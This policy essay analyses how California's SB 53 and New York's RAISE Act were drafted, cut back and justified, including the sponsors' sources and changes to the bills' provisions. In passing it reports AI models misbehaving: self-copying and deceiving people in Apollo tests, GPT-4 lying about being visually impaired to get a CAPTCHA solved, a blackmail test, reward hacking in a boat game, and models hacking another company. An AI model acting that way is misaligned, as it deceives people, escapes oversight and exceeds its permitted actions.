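Bores gave a legal reason for leaving out the whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) quotes him as saying that New York's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct. The Institute for Law & AI's comparison of the two states largely supports him. New York's general law, unlike California's, extends to contractors and protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no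 law is broken and only one person is at risk. In this respect, contractors are better protected under New York's general law than under California's special AI law.

Bores was right to say "most". Under the existing law, a worker who fears that a model might one day help someone build a weapon may struggle to show a "specific" danger, whereas the March draft referred to a risk. The existing law may also do little for people employed in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Still, the May letter had not attacked the whistleblower section directly, which makes it less likely that Bores was hiding a concession to industry.

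The usual account of the two bills therefore fits one of them much better than the other. Whistleblower protection made up half of the first SB 53 draft, and a reduced version stayed in the final law. It was also one of the RAISE Act's four original requirements, but the sponsors dropped it before the New York legislature voted. Even specialist committee staff in Sacramento missed the change. When they compared the two bills in September 2025, they cited an earlier version of the RAISE Act and wrote that it included whistleblower protections for employees and contractors.

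### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul did not act on the bill until December. She then replaced its entire text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Her version dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and the requirement for detailed safety standards that would reasonably reduce the risk of harm.

AI companies and startups had been urging Hochul to follow California more closely. San Francisco Public Press named OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future among those lobbying for this. Leading the Future began running ads in Bores's congressional district the same week Hochul sent back her version. The ads claimed that the RAISE Act would "crush jobs" and fail to keep people safe.

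New York had a reasonable case for matching California, since a developer that sells the same model in both states would need only one safety plan and one set of procedures. But New York could have matched California's disclosure rules and still kept its release ban, because a company can obey a stricter rule in one state without breaking the law in another. Copying SB 53 also meant copying the cuts that Wiener had made in September to satisfy his own opponents.

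The talks nearly failed. The New York politics magazine City & State reported in *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) that Hochul at first treated her proposal as a final offer, while legislators would not accept so much weakening. The legislators then won back several points. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a reasonable belief that one had occurred would be enough to require a report. Their safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" them. New York would set up a new office to oversee the law.

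Hochul signed the act on 19 December on those terms. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors stressed how the act went beyond SB 53. Bores told City & State that they had proved California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

The 72-hour deadline was a smaller victory than it seemed, because the agreed text also adopted California's definition of an incident. Under the June bill, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its safety controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final act requires developers to report the same kinds of incident as California does, only faster. The narrower definition mattered within a year, when OpenAI's models hacked another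 company in an incident that SB 53 did not cover, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The sponsors also failed to keep the test based on computing costs. A revenue test can miss a startup that has raised billions of dollars but sells little, or a Chinese developer with low revenue. California's trade groups had called the same revenue threshold a mistake, citing DeepSeek, but industry still persuaded New York to copy the law that contained it.

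### The 2026 chapter amendment

Hochul had signed the June text, so the legislature still had to pass the version it had agreed on with her. That chapter amendment, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the main article of the original. Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026.

Lawyers and journalists described the amendments differently. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) emphasised the new reporting and registration duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's guide for clients, said the core transparency requirements remained "largely intact". It also pointed to the narrower definition of a large developer, the lower fines, and a delay in enforcement until January 2027. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither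 mentions the removal of the release ban, which had made the RAISE Act more than a transparency law.

The fines fell by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold to qualify as large.

New York now relies on companies' own promises instead of a release ban. A large developer must write a plan explaining how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the state can fine it for breaking that plan. If the plan rules out releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, releasing such a model would violate the law. But the company decides what the plan says and can relax it later, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The June text would have let the attorney general argue in court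 that a model was too dangerous to release even if the developer had followed its plan.

The amendment did add one duty that neither California's law nor the June text had imposed. Every two years, large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts with the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and they must pay a share of the cost of running the law. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, but they do not have to prove that their models are safe. This is a modest form of registration, which Altman had suggested to Congress in 2023 as an alternative to licensing.

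### Catastrophic risk in the final laws

Despite these cuts, both laws are still about catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act's casualty threshold even fell by about half. The original RAISE Act covered two kinds of danger, weapons of mass destruction and serious crimes committed by a model acting largely on its own. The Californian definition added a third, a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which was one of the fears behind the 2023 extinction statement.

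The transparency requirements depend on this definition because large developers' safety plans, reports on new models and confidential reports on internal use must all cover catastrophic risk. Biased hiring software and deepfakes would not normally trigger these requirements, however much harm they did.

Wiener, Bores and Gounardes gave up audits, large fines and, in New York, a ban on dangerous releases. Catastrophic risk, rather than transparency itself, remained the purpose of their bills, because the laws mainly make developers disclose how they deal with that risk. In the findings that open New York's chapter amendment, the legislature cited concern that advanced AI could have capabilities that "pose catastrophic risks". It also noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them published enough information to protect the public.

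## What the sponsors gave as their reasons

For most of 2025 Bores and Gounardes argued openly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and in July they quoted Altman in support. Wiener emphasized transparency first and relied mainly on the experts Newsom had appointed. The claim that the sponsors dropped the companies' warnings therefore fits California better than New York. Even there, the change was smaller than it looks, because Wiener's statement of purpose for SB 1047 had quoted no executives either.

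### New York before the vote

Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, summarises the sponsor memo for the RAISE Act. According to the firm, the memo cited 2024 tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that checks AI models for deceptive behaviour, in which models tried to copy themselves and deceive people. It also cited public warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and others that AI was rapidly approaching critical levels of risk, and acknowledgements from people in the industry that federal regulation would not arrive in time.

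Developers' own warnings were therefore part of the official case for the bill. The firm does not say who spoke for OpenAI and Anthropic, or where, so the memo may have relied on chief executives, company documents or both.

Bores had less need than most legislators to cite chief executives as authorities on AI, because he had worked in technology for nearly ten years and had a master's degree in computer science. In a spring 2025 interview on *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast about AI, he described himself as optimistic about the technology in the short term and wary in the long term. He said AI would probably not rank near the top in a poll of his constituents' concerns, but that when he mentioned his background, they usually thanked him and told him they were terrified.

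On 12 May, four days after Altman's Senate testimony, Gounardes and Bores published a joint statement against the proposed moratorium, *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* (Gounardes, 2025). They cited "repeated warnings from scientists, engineers, and international bodies" and did not mention Altman or any other executive, although the release linked to an Anthropic article in favour of targeted regulation. They also said AI systems could discriminate and manipulate. The RAISE Act does not deal with those harms, but the moratorium would have blocked state laws that do.

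The sponsors cited a company much more directly when the bill passed a month later. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared the bill to seatbelts and airbags in a car carrying a child. His office's background notes reported OpenAI's finding that its newest model could help experts plan how to recreate a biological threat that was already known. The notes added that the model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. OpenAI had published the finding in a system card in April, not in a speech.

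Bores made a simpler argument that day, saying that developers had promised to keep people safe and the bill "simply ensures that they keep their promises", according to MLex's *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025). Wiener also argued that SB 53 would hold companies to commitments they had already made.

### "Sam Altman is right"

In July, while the bill was waiting for Hochul's decision, Altman warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". He said he had tried to "flash the warning lights" but that "the world is not taking us seriously".

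Gounardes and Bores replied on 31 July in a press release, *Sam Altman is Right* (New York State Senate, 2025). "Sam Altman is right: the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now," they said. They said that developers, scientists, international bodies and "the literal godfathers of AI", a nickname for a few pioneering researchers, kept warning of cyberattacks, bioweapons and severe financial crimes. They accused "Big Tech and venture capitalists" of paying for a disinformation campaign against the bill. They concluded that they had no need to spin the RAISE Act because "Altman and other AI leaders are making the case for us".

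The strongest evidence against the usual account is that the sponsors of the more demanding of the two bills cited Altman in support of it less than three months after his Senate testimony. They used his warning as evidence that the danger was real and as political cover for Hochul, who could hardly seem hostile to technology for sharing a worry with the head of OpenAI.

But the sponsors credited Altman with more than he had said. In the remarks they quoted, he described a danger and complained that people were ignoring it, but he did not ask for a law. The sponsors also did not mention that he preferred light-touch federal rules. They treated him as separate from the industry that was fighting them, which became harder to defend once Leading the Future launched that August with backing from OpenAI's president.

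The release also came out after the legislature had voted in June, so it shows how the sponsors wanted to persuade Hochul and the public, not what had persuaded their colleagues.

Three weeks later, Gounardes (2025) noted in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice. He and Bores said opponents had repeatedly told them that safeguards like theirs were bad for business or impossible to follow. The companies' signatures, they said, showed this "was always a lie".

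Ten days earlier, OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same code and asked Newsom to treat companies that signed it as already complying with California's rules. The sponsors were right that a company able to write a safety plan for the EU could write one for New York, but that leaves open whether New York needed a separate plan.

The August statement repeats much of the July one, including the references to cyberattacks, bioweapons and the godfathers of AI. However, its list of people giving warnings begins with "experts" and leaves out developers. One missing word is weak evidence that the sponsors were losing faith in the companies as witnesses. Another possible reason for the omission is that relying on developers' honesty would have been awkward in a statement accusing the bill's opponents of lying.

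When Hochul signed the act in December, the sponsors cited no executive or company document. In their release, published by the New York State Senate, Gounardes said "Big tech oligarchs" were happy to put profits ahead of safety, and Bores said the public should be in charge of the future, "not a handful of AI giants". As evidence of danger, they cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by expert advisers from 30 countries. Leading the Future had spent the previous month campaigning against Bores, so his change of tone towards the companies is not surprising.

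### Bores on the race between companies

In the autumn, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Bores cited the companies' talk of competition as a reason to regulate them. He began *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, an essay in Transformer, by noting that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all said they were in a race in which every second counted.

He gives the example of Company A, which spends six months testing a model for safety, while Company B spends three, launches first and takes some of A's customers. Company A then cuts its testing to three months for the next model, and both keep cutting. Neither wants its model to hurt anyone, but each loses money if it alone is careful. A legal minimum for testing would let both companies test properly without either falling behind.

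This argument depends only on the claim that competition is fierce, not on any executive admitting to being afraid. The companies were making that claim more forcefully in 2025 than in 2023, so in this respect their new message helped Bores.

The argument works less well for competition with China. A New York law could stop OpenAI and Anthropic from cutting testing to compete with each other, but OpenAI had argued in March that states would find it harder to enforce their laws against Chinese developers. If American companies were cutting their testing mainly because of Chinese rivals, a state minimum would not remove that pressure. Bores did not discuss this in the essay, but he did answer the more common objection that regulation drives business away, pointing out that Wall Street had stayed after New York set cybersecurity rules for financial companies in 2017.

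Bores also wrote that frontier laboratories "acknowledge that their models could enable catastrophic harms", and added that acknowledging a danger does not prevent it. He supported this with outside research, including a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training used chatbots to identify, in under an hour, viruses that could cause a pandemic and ways to obtain them. The staff analysis of SB 53 describes the same exercise. Neither Bores nor the staff said what the students could have found with an ordinary search engine, so the exercise does not show how much danger the chatbots added.

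In October, he told TechSpective, a technology news site, that the bill "is focused on catastrophic harms," such as biological threats and attacks on critical infrastructure. He said other bills dealt with bias and discrimination.

### Wiener's case for SB 53

Wiener made catastrophe less prominent but still mentioned it. His statement of purpose appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July. He began with Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the Working Group that followed, and cited no one else. He drew on the Working Group's report to refer to growing evidence of severe risks, including "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". He then described the bill's publication, reporting and whistleblower provisions, and ended by saying California could show that safety "does not stifle success".

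The committee heard the bill again on 11 September, after Wiener had cut it back. In his opening remarks, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he described the Working Group, listed the amendments and praised the public computing cluster. He mentioned danger in one sentence, saying that AI had incredible benefits but "there are also risks". He had an ordinary reason to be brief, because the members had already considered the bill in July and were meeting to review the changes.

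The committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, then asked Wiener to describe the worst that could happen. He talked about nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and about models that would make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid. He said these concerns had all "sort of come out from the labs". He also mentioned chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, but admitted that these cases might not fall within the bill's definitions.

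When a colleague pressed him about danger, Wiener still relied on the companies as a source, but he did not name an executive or a document. When Dixon asked whether criminals would obey the law, he talked again about transparency and described the bill as "light touch". She also asked why the large platforms were not taking a position, and he said he could not speak for them. An Anthropic representative had told the committee a few minutes earlier that the company supported the bill, but Wiener did not mention this. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

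Later that month, after the bill passed, Senator Scott Wiener's press office published *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a collection of endorsements that gave the companies a larger role. Its introduction concentrates on transparency, public computing and whistleblowers, but further down Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, says that researchers and "the leaders of major AI companies agree that AI could potentially cause catastrophes". He complains that AI companies face fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

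The office also wrote in its own words that the most advanced developers acknowledged "increasing risks of catastrophic damage". It supported this by quoting the Working Group's finding that the companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". It added OpenAI's and Anthropic's names to the quotation in brackets.

In another endorsement of the bill, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, also made an argument about competition. He said that for America to win the AI race, people needed to know that AI was safe.

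After Newsom signed the bill, Wiener explained his thinking at more length on *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. He said he first became interested in AI safety through dinners and conversations with startup founders and AI lab employees, who told him they were worried about relying on non-binding promises. If he remembered correctly, the insiders who persuaded him were mostly people whose names never appeared in a committee analysis, and a chief executive's change of tone would not have ended their worries.

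Scott Wiener said the AI companies' chief executives had gone to Congress, the White House and an international summit in Seoul to promise safety testing, but when he tried to write this into law with SB 1047, "now they all hate that". He was exaggerating, since Anthropic gave the amended bill qualified support.

Wiener called SB 1047 a liability law and said that this approach "didn't fly", so SB 53 was a transparency law. A company with no safety policy could comply by saying publicly that it had none, but he thought few would, because they would be criticized for it. He wanted whistleblower protections so that employees could report dangers even when no law had been broken.

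### Twelve documents compared

The table classifies twelve documents and statements by the reasons the sponsors gave and the sources they relied on. A reason counts only if a sponsor or the sponsor's office used it to argue for the bill, not if they merely described a provision. "Official panel" means the Working Group or the International AI Safety Report. The totals are only a rough guide because the sample is small, was chosen and coded by hand, and has twice as many entries from New York as from California.

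| Date in 2025 | Document | Reasons given | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to June | RAISE sponsor memo, as summarised by Fisher Phillips and MultiState | Catastrophe; whistleblowers in the March version | Company statements, scientists |
| 12 May | Gounardes and Bores on the moratorium | General harm | Scientists, engineers, international bodies |
| 12 June | Gounardes on the Senate vote | Catastrophe, fairness between firms | Company document, official panel |
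| 16 July | Wiener's statement of purpose for SB 53 | Transparency, catastrophe, whistleblowers | Official panel |
| 31 July | "Sam Altman is Right" | Catastrophe | Executive, scientists, official panel |
| 21 August | Gounardes and Bores on the European code | Catastrophe | Companies' commitments, scientists, official panel |
| 11 September | Wiener at the Assembly hearing | Transparency, whistleblowers; catastrophe when asked | Official panel; "the labs" when asked |
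| September | Endorsements collected by Senator Scott Wiener's office | Transparency, whistleblowers, catastrophe, fairness between firms | Official panel, company documents, scientists |
| 17 October | Bores in TechSpective | Catastrophe | None |
| 21 October | Wiener on the Lawfare podcast | Transparency, whistleblowers, catastrophe | Executives' promises, official panel |
| Autumn | Bores in Transformer | Fairness between firms, catastrophe | Executives, companies' admissions, scientists |
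| 19 December | Gounardes and Bores on the signing | Catastrophe | Official panel |

The sponsors mention catastrophe in 11 of the 12 entries. They give transparency as a reason in only four, all of them Wiener's. Those four also cover whistleblowers. The only New York entry that does so is the sponsor memo, in the version written before Bores removed the whistleblower section from the bill. The usual account is therefore wrong about the New York sponsors' reasons and incomplete about Wiener's, because he added transparency and whistleblower protection to his argument about catastrophe and put them first.

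Eight of the 12 entries cite AI companies, though two of these rely on the companies' promises, not their statements about danger. "Sam Altman is Right" is the only entry that quotes a named executive's warning, unless the sponsor memo does too. Sponsors cited an official panel in eight entries. Even the New York sponsors quoted the report by Newsom's Working Group, calling it only "one recent report".

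Bores and Gounardes seem to have chosen what to cite based a lot on what was in the news. They cited OpenAI's test results in June, Altman's remarks in July and the European code in August. The July release makes it very unlikely that they had decided company leaders were no longer worth quoting.

### From speeches to test results

The kind of company statement that supporters used changed more clearly. In 2024, legislative staff in Sacramento quoted Altman and named the chief executives who had signed the Statement on AI Risk. In their July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the statement one sentence and described the executives who signed it only as "heads of major AI companies". They cited Altman by name for predicting that AGI might be "a few thousand days" away, and Amodei for an old experiment in which an AI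 program learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing.

For evidence of danger, the staff relied more on what companies had reported about particular models. They took one example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which said the model had tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and had claimed to be visually impaired. They took another from Anthropic's card for Claude 4, which described the blackmail test that Amodei had also written about in June. Two more came from the Working Group's report. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reported the biological findings that Gounardes cited in June.

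A system card is harder for a company to disown than a speech, because the company has published it about a product it is selling and has described the tests behind it. A company can say that a speaker was talking loosely, has since changed their mind or was describing the distant future, but to retract a finding it would have to say that the tests were flawed or that newer ones gave a different answer. A system card can also be used against a company whose leaders prefer to talk about other things. Pichai had played down risk in Paris, but Google's own report on Gemini described a possible danger.

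The June release also turned a careful document into a simple warning. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported mixed results from several biological tests. In one, the models had to find and fix serious errors in 108 laboratory procedures, and OpenAI compared their scores with those of 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. The scientists' combined answers scored 54 percent, and every model scored lower. Only one version of o3, which could browse the internet and would not refuse dangerous requests, beat the median scientist's 42 percent.

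The models did better on obscure practical questions about making biological weapons. None reached the experts' combined score of 80 percent, but both o3 and o4-mini scored above 63 percent, the threshold for the top fifth of individual experts. In a separate test of dangerous knowledge, versions without safeguards could put together information about every stage of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. The versions OpenAI planned to sell consistently refused to help with operational planning.

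OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but that "this risk is limited" because such experts already knew a great deal. An internal safety group decided that neither model had reached the company's "High" level of danger in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. Gounardes's release left out both points. It also left out OpenAI's prediction that its models would soon reach the High level for biology, which would have strengthened his case. California committee staff quoted the passage more fully, so their readers could see that the model had not yet crossed the threshold.

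Gounardes has a partial defence. OpenAI's admission that the model was close to helping novices deserves more trust than its assurance that the risk was limited, because the admission was against the company's interest. But readers needed to see both statements to judge that for themselves.

OpenAI's prediction soon came close to coming true. On 18 June, eight days after Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that the company expected its next models to be more dangerous. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company's defences would need "near perfection" and that blocking 99 percent of harmful uses would not be enough. Anthropic had already added precautions when it released Claude 4 in May.

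In July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out multi-step tasks, and said it was treating the model as High in biology and chemistry. According to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), the company thought the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". This admission committed OpenAI to more than signing a statement about extinction would have, because the company's own rules required stronger safeguards for a model at that level. When Gounardes and Bores published their release nine days after Semafor's report, they quoted Altman's remarks but did not mention the model, probably because a famous person's frustration made a better headline than a category in a technical report.

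System cards are also less useful than speeches in some ways. OpenAI did not ask for a law in its card, so legislators could not cite it to show that the industry wanted regulation. Most voters have never heard of system cards, and one gives a governor little political cover. The evidence comes from the company being regulated, which chose most of the tests, set the thresholds and decided what to publish. OpenAI did let outside groups, including Apollo Research, run some tests. Apollo thought o3 and o4-mini were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming against their users or developers.

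The California committee's staff also noticed that the cards varied widely in detail, so some models could look safer than others simply because their developers had reported less. A legislator who relies on these documents will find the most to criticize in the most candid company, which may give other companies a reason to publish less.

The staff used this weakness as an argument for SB 53. They cited the Working Group's comparison with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and said legislators needed to see what AI developers knew about their own models. OpenAI and Google had published their findings voluntarily, so the comparison applied more to what a company might do in future than to what these two had done. At the staff's suggestion, Wiener agreed to make developers publish the danger thresholds they used and report whether each new model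 had reached them.

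## Whether the companies' turn caused the sponsors' choice

Wiener had published his whistleblower text, and Bores had introduced the RAISE Act, before OpenAI asked the federal government to override state laws and before Altman told the Senate that prior approval would be disastrous. So the companies' turn in 2025 is unlikely to be the main reason for the two men's first proposals. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 explains much more, because Wiener needed a bill the same governor would sign.

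Wiener is also the only sponsor who put transparency and whistleblower protections first. Bores and Gounardes kept arguing about catastrophe, and Hochul cut their bill down to a transparency law. Four things could have influenced Wiener: the companies' retreat from their warnings, the veto and the expert panel that followed it, the need for a bill that could pass, and the threat of federal preemption.

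| Date | Companies and Washington | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and announces the Working Group |
| 8–9 January 2025 | | Wiener announces SB 53; the press describes Bores's draft |
| January and February | DeepSeek causes alarm; Vance and Pichai stress opportunity in Paris | |
| Late February | | Wiener publishes SB 53's whistleblower and computing provisions |
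| 5 March | | Bores introduces the RAISE Act |
| 13 March | OpenAI asks for preemption | |
| 18 March | | The Working Group releases its draft |
| 8 May | Altman testifies | |
| 22 May | The House passes the moratorium | |
| June | | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act; the Working Group publishes its final report on 17 June |
| 1 July | The Senate removes the moratorium | |
| 9 July | | Wiener adds publication and reporting duties |
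| 5 September | | Wiener cuts the bill back |
| 29 September | | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December | Trump signs his order against state AI laws | Hochul rewrites the RAISE Act and signs it |

### The companies' retreat

If the companies' retreat from catastrophic-risk warnings had caused the sponsors' choice, we would expect Wiener to have changed his case after it happened and supporters of both bills to have stopped citing the companies. Someone involved would probably also have mentioned the retreat as a reason.

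The dates mostly don't fit the idea that the companies' turn caused the sponsors' choice. Wiener published his whistleblower text about two weeks before OpenAI's submission and more than two months before Altman's testimony. Bores's plans were even older. A January 2025 MIT Technology Review story, which Government Technology republished, describes a draft of the RAISE Act with safety plans and outside audits. According to a copy of the story on Longterm Wiki, the draft also protected whistleblowers.

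An earlier retreat could have mattered during one short period. KQED reported that Wiener promised "safeguards for the development of AI frontier models" in the placeholder text of SB 53, which he announced on 8 January. The detailed version he published at the end of February contained no safety duties for developers. The DeepSeek alarm and the Paris summit came between the two versions, and Wiener may have noticed the change of mood and lowered his ambitions. But he had already told KQED in January that he might add the Working Group's recommendations once they came out. Bores saw the same news and kept the safety plans, audits and whistleblower protections in his bill.

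The companies' opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 is a more plausible cause of the sponsors' choice than their 2025 turn. It had already made them awkward to cite in support of a second bill. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues on the Lawfare podcast that he had sent early drafts of SB 1047 to people who later opposed it, and that some of them had first told him it looked reasonable. That gave him good reason not to rely on the industry's expressions of support.

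Yet Senator Scott Wiener was still citing the companies on the day of the veto. In a statement published by his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said that AI developers "acknowledge that the risks these models present to the public are real". His allies did the same a year later. The Senate Rules Committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 quotes a letter in which a coalition that included the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's co-sponsors, wrote that large developers "themselves warn that their AI systems could pose serious risks". Developers' own warnings were therefore still part of the case for SB 53 in the week the legislature passed it, although the coalition devoted far more of its letter to the Working Group.

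Wiener, Bores, Gounardes, their aides and allied advocates are not known to have attributed the change in the sponsors' argument to the companies' change of tone. The closest known exchange took place on the Lawfare podcast in October 2025. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and co-host, suggested to Wiener that momentum had shifted away from AI safety over the previous six to 12 months. Wiener agreed that the pendulum had swung "back and forth a little bit", but said legislators had to make the right policy regardless. He blamed the federal government for wanting "pure accelerationism" and did not mention Altman.

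This silence proves little by itself, since few politicians would volunteer that they had lost their best witnesses. But Wiener did criticize the companies in the same interview, complaining that they had promised safety testing and then hated his attempt to put it into law. If he had also thought their new tone was hurting SB 53, he could easily have said so.

### The veto and the Working Group

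If the veto caused Wiener's changes, they should follow the panel's timetable and resemble its recommendations. Wiener should also have been talking about the panel before the companies' turn.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by size and cost, which he wrote could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", which seems to mean evidence of what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing. But he rejected the idea that California had no role in risks to national security, an argument close to the one OpenAI had made to Wiener that summer.

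Newsom accepted that the danger was real, but he did not mention the executives' warnings. In 2024 those warnings were still recent and legislative staff had quoted them at length, yet SB 1047 failed anyway. Wiener therefore would have had a reason to look for other evidence even if every chief executive had kept repeating the 2023 statement. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", but in the same statement he said he looked forward to working with the governor's new panel.

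Three people led the Working Group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Twenty other researchers contributed. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Wiener said on the podcast that the panel included two opponents of his bill and one person who was more sympathetic. The draft's outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had supported SB 1047.

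The final report, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, set out eight principles and did not argue for or against any bill. Its "trust but verify" approach meant drawing on the industry's expertise while having independent ways to check its claims. The panel suggested that policymakers could:

- require developers to disclose more about how they acquire data, keep models safe and secure, test them before release and track their effects afterwards;
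- collect reports of harmful incidents, with developers obliged to report and users free to do so;
- protect whistleblowers who report in good faith on dangers that break no law;
- give legal protection to outsiders who test models.

The panel also answered Newsom's demand for evidence by arguing that good evidence includes modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons, as well as harms that have already happened. That allowed Wiener to argue about future catastrophes without relying on a chief executive's word. Because Li had fought SB 1047, the industry could less easily dismiss a report with her name on it than one from Wiener's usual allies. But she had opposed a particular bill, not transparency in general, so the report was only partly a statement against interest.

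Wiener did roughly what he had said he would do. In January he told KQED that he would look closely at the panel's recommendations and might include some or all of them, and he added publication and reporting duties 22 days after the final report came out. His account on the podcast in October matches this, but the January interview is better evidence because he gave it before the panel had recommended anything, and people often revise their account of their motives after they have won.

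The coalition's letter matches the bill to the panel's findings in four areas: published safety plans, reports on testing before release, incident reporting, and protection for employees who reveal dangers that are not illegal. The resemblance is close, but the coalition supported the bill and so had reason to stress it. Wiener also left one of Newsom's main objections unanswered, because SB 53 still selects models by the computing power used to train them rather than by how people use them. The panel gave Wiener some support on this point by calling thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".

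The Working Group's influence does not explain everything in SB 53. Wiener took the whistleblower provisions from SB 1047 and published them about three weeks before the panel released its draft, so neither the panel nor the companies' turn gave him the idea. In late August the bill lost its independent audits, even though the panel had called third-party evaluations a key instrument of transparency. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the enforcement that remained as more "trust" than "verify".

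### A bill that could pass

The need to pass a bill explains both gaps. It would lead Wiener to drop whatever had attracted the most opposition, keep what few people minded, and concede more as the governor's decision approached.

In January Wiener told KQED that he had been talking to supporters and critics of SB 1047 to see "if we can build more support". In February he kept the two parts of SB 1047 that he later called the least controversial. The votes support this description, since three Senate committees approved SB 53 with no votes against it and the full Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May.

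The most important thing Wiener left out was liability. When he expanded the bill in July, he ended one social media message with "No liability", according to MultiState. Investors and trade groups had attacked SB 1047 above all for making developers liable, and some had wrongly suggested that developers could go to prison if others misused their models. The Working Group had said little about liability, so Wiener could leave it out and still say he was following the governor's experts.

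Opposition to SB 53 was quieter than opposition to SB 1047. Transformer reported that companies now complained mostly in Wiener's office, about paperwork, trade secrets and differing state laws, and less in newspaper articles. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had recently left the White House as an AI adviser, put the chance of Newsom signing SB 53 at about 75 percent. Senate staff recorded the Assembly vote as 45 to 7, compared with 49 to 15 for SB 1047.

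Wiener was also bargaining with people who could block the bill. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported in late August that he was negotiating with technology industry opponents and trying to persuade Newsom to sign. Adam Billen of Encode, another co-sponsor, told the Assembly hearing on 11 September that the latest amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others, according to the CalMatters transcript. Newsom's staff had therefore helped shape the bill before it reached him.

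Wiener said that polls, including one run jointly by supporters and opponents, had shown nearly 80 percent support for SB 1047. Kevin Frazier, the podcast's other host, doubted that polls on AI mean much, because most people know little about it. But if Wiener believed the figures, he needed a new argument to persuade Newsom and had little reason to find one for the public.

The companies strongly influenced the sponsors' choice because they could help defeat a bill, not because they had stopped warning about catastrophic risk. If Altman had repeated his 2023 warnings in May 2025 while the industry lobbied just as hard against liability, Wiener would still have had to leave liability out.

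Bores learned from SB 1047 too. "We focused a lot on what the feedback was for 1047," he told MIT Technology Review. On *The Cognitive Revolution*, he said he set a threshold of $100 million in training costs because critics had feared that earlier proposals would cover startups. He also exempted academic research. But he probably cared about more than passing a bill, since he included a ban on releasing dangerous models and kept it until Hochul removed it.

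Hochul gave no public reason for the rewrite. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) say California's approach likely seemed less vulnerable to an industry backlash. This is an informed guess, not testimony from anyone in her office. Singer was one of the two lead writers of the Working Group's report, so he is not a neutral judge of its approach's appeal.

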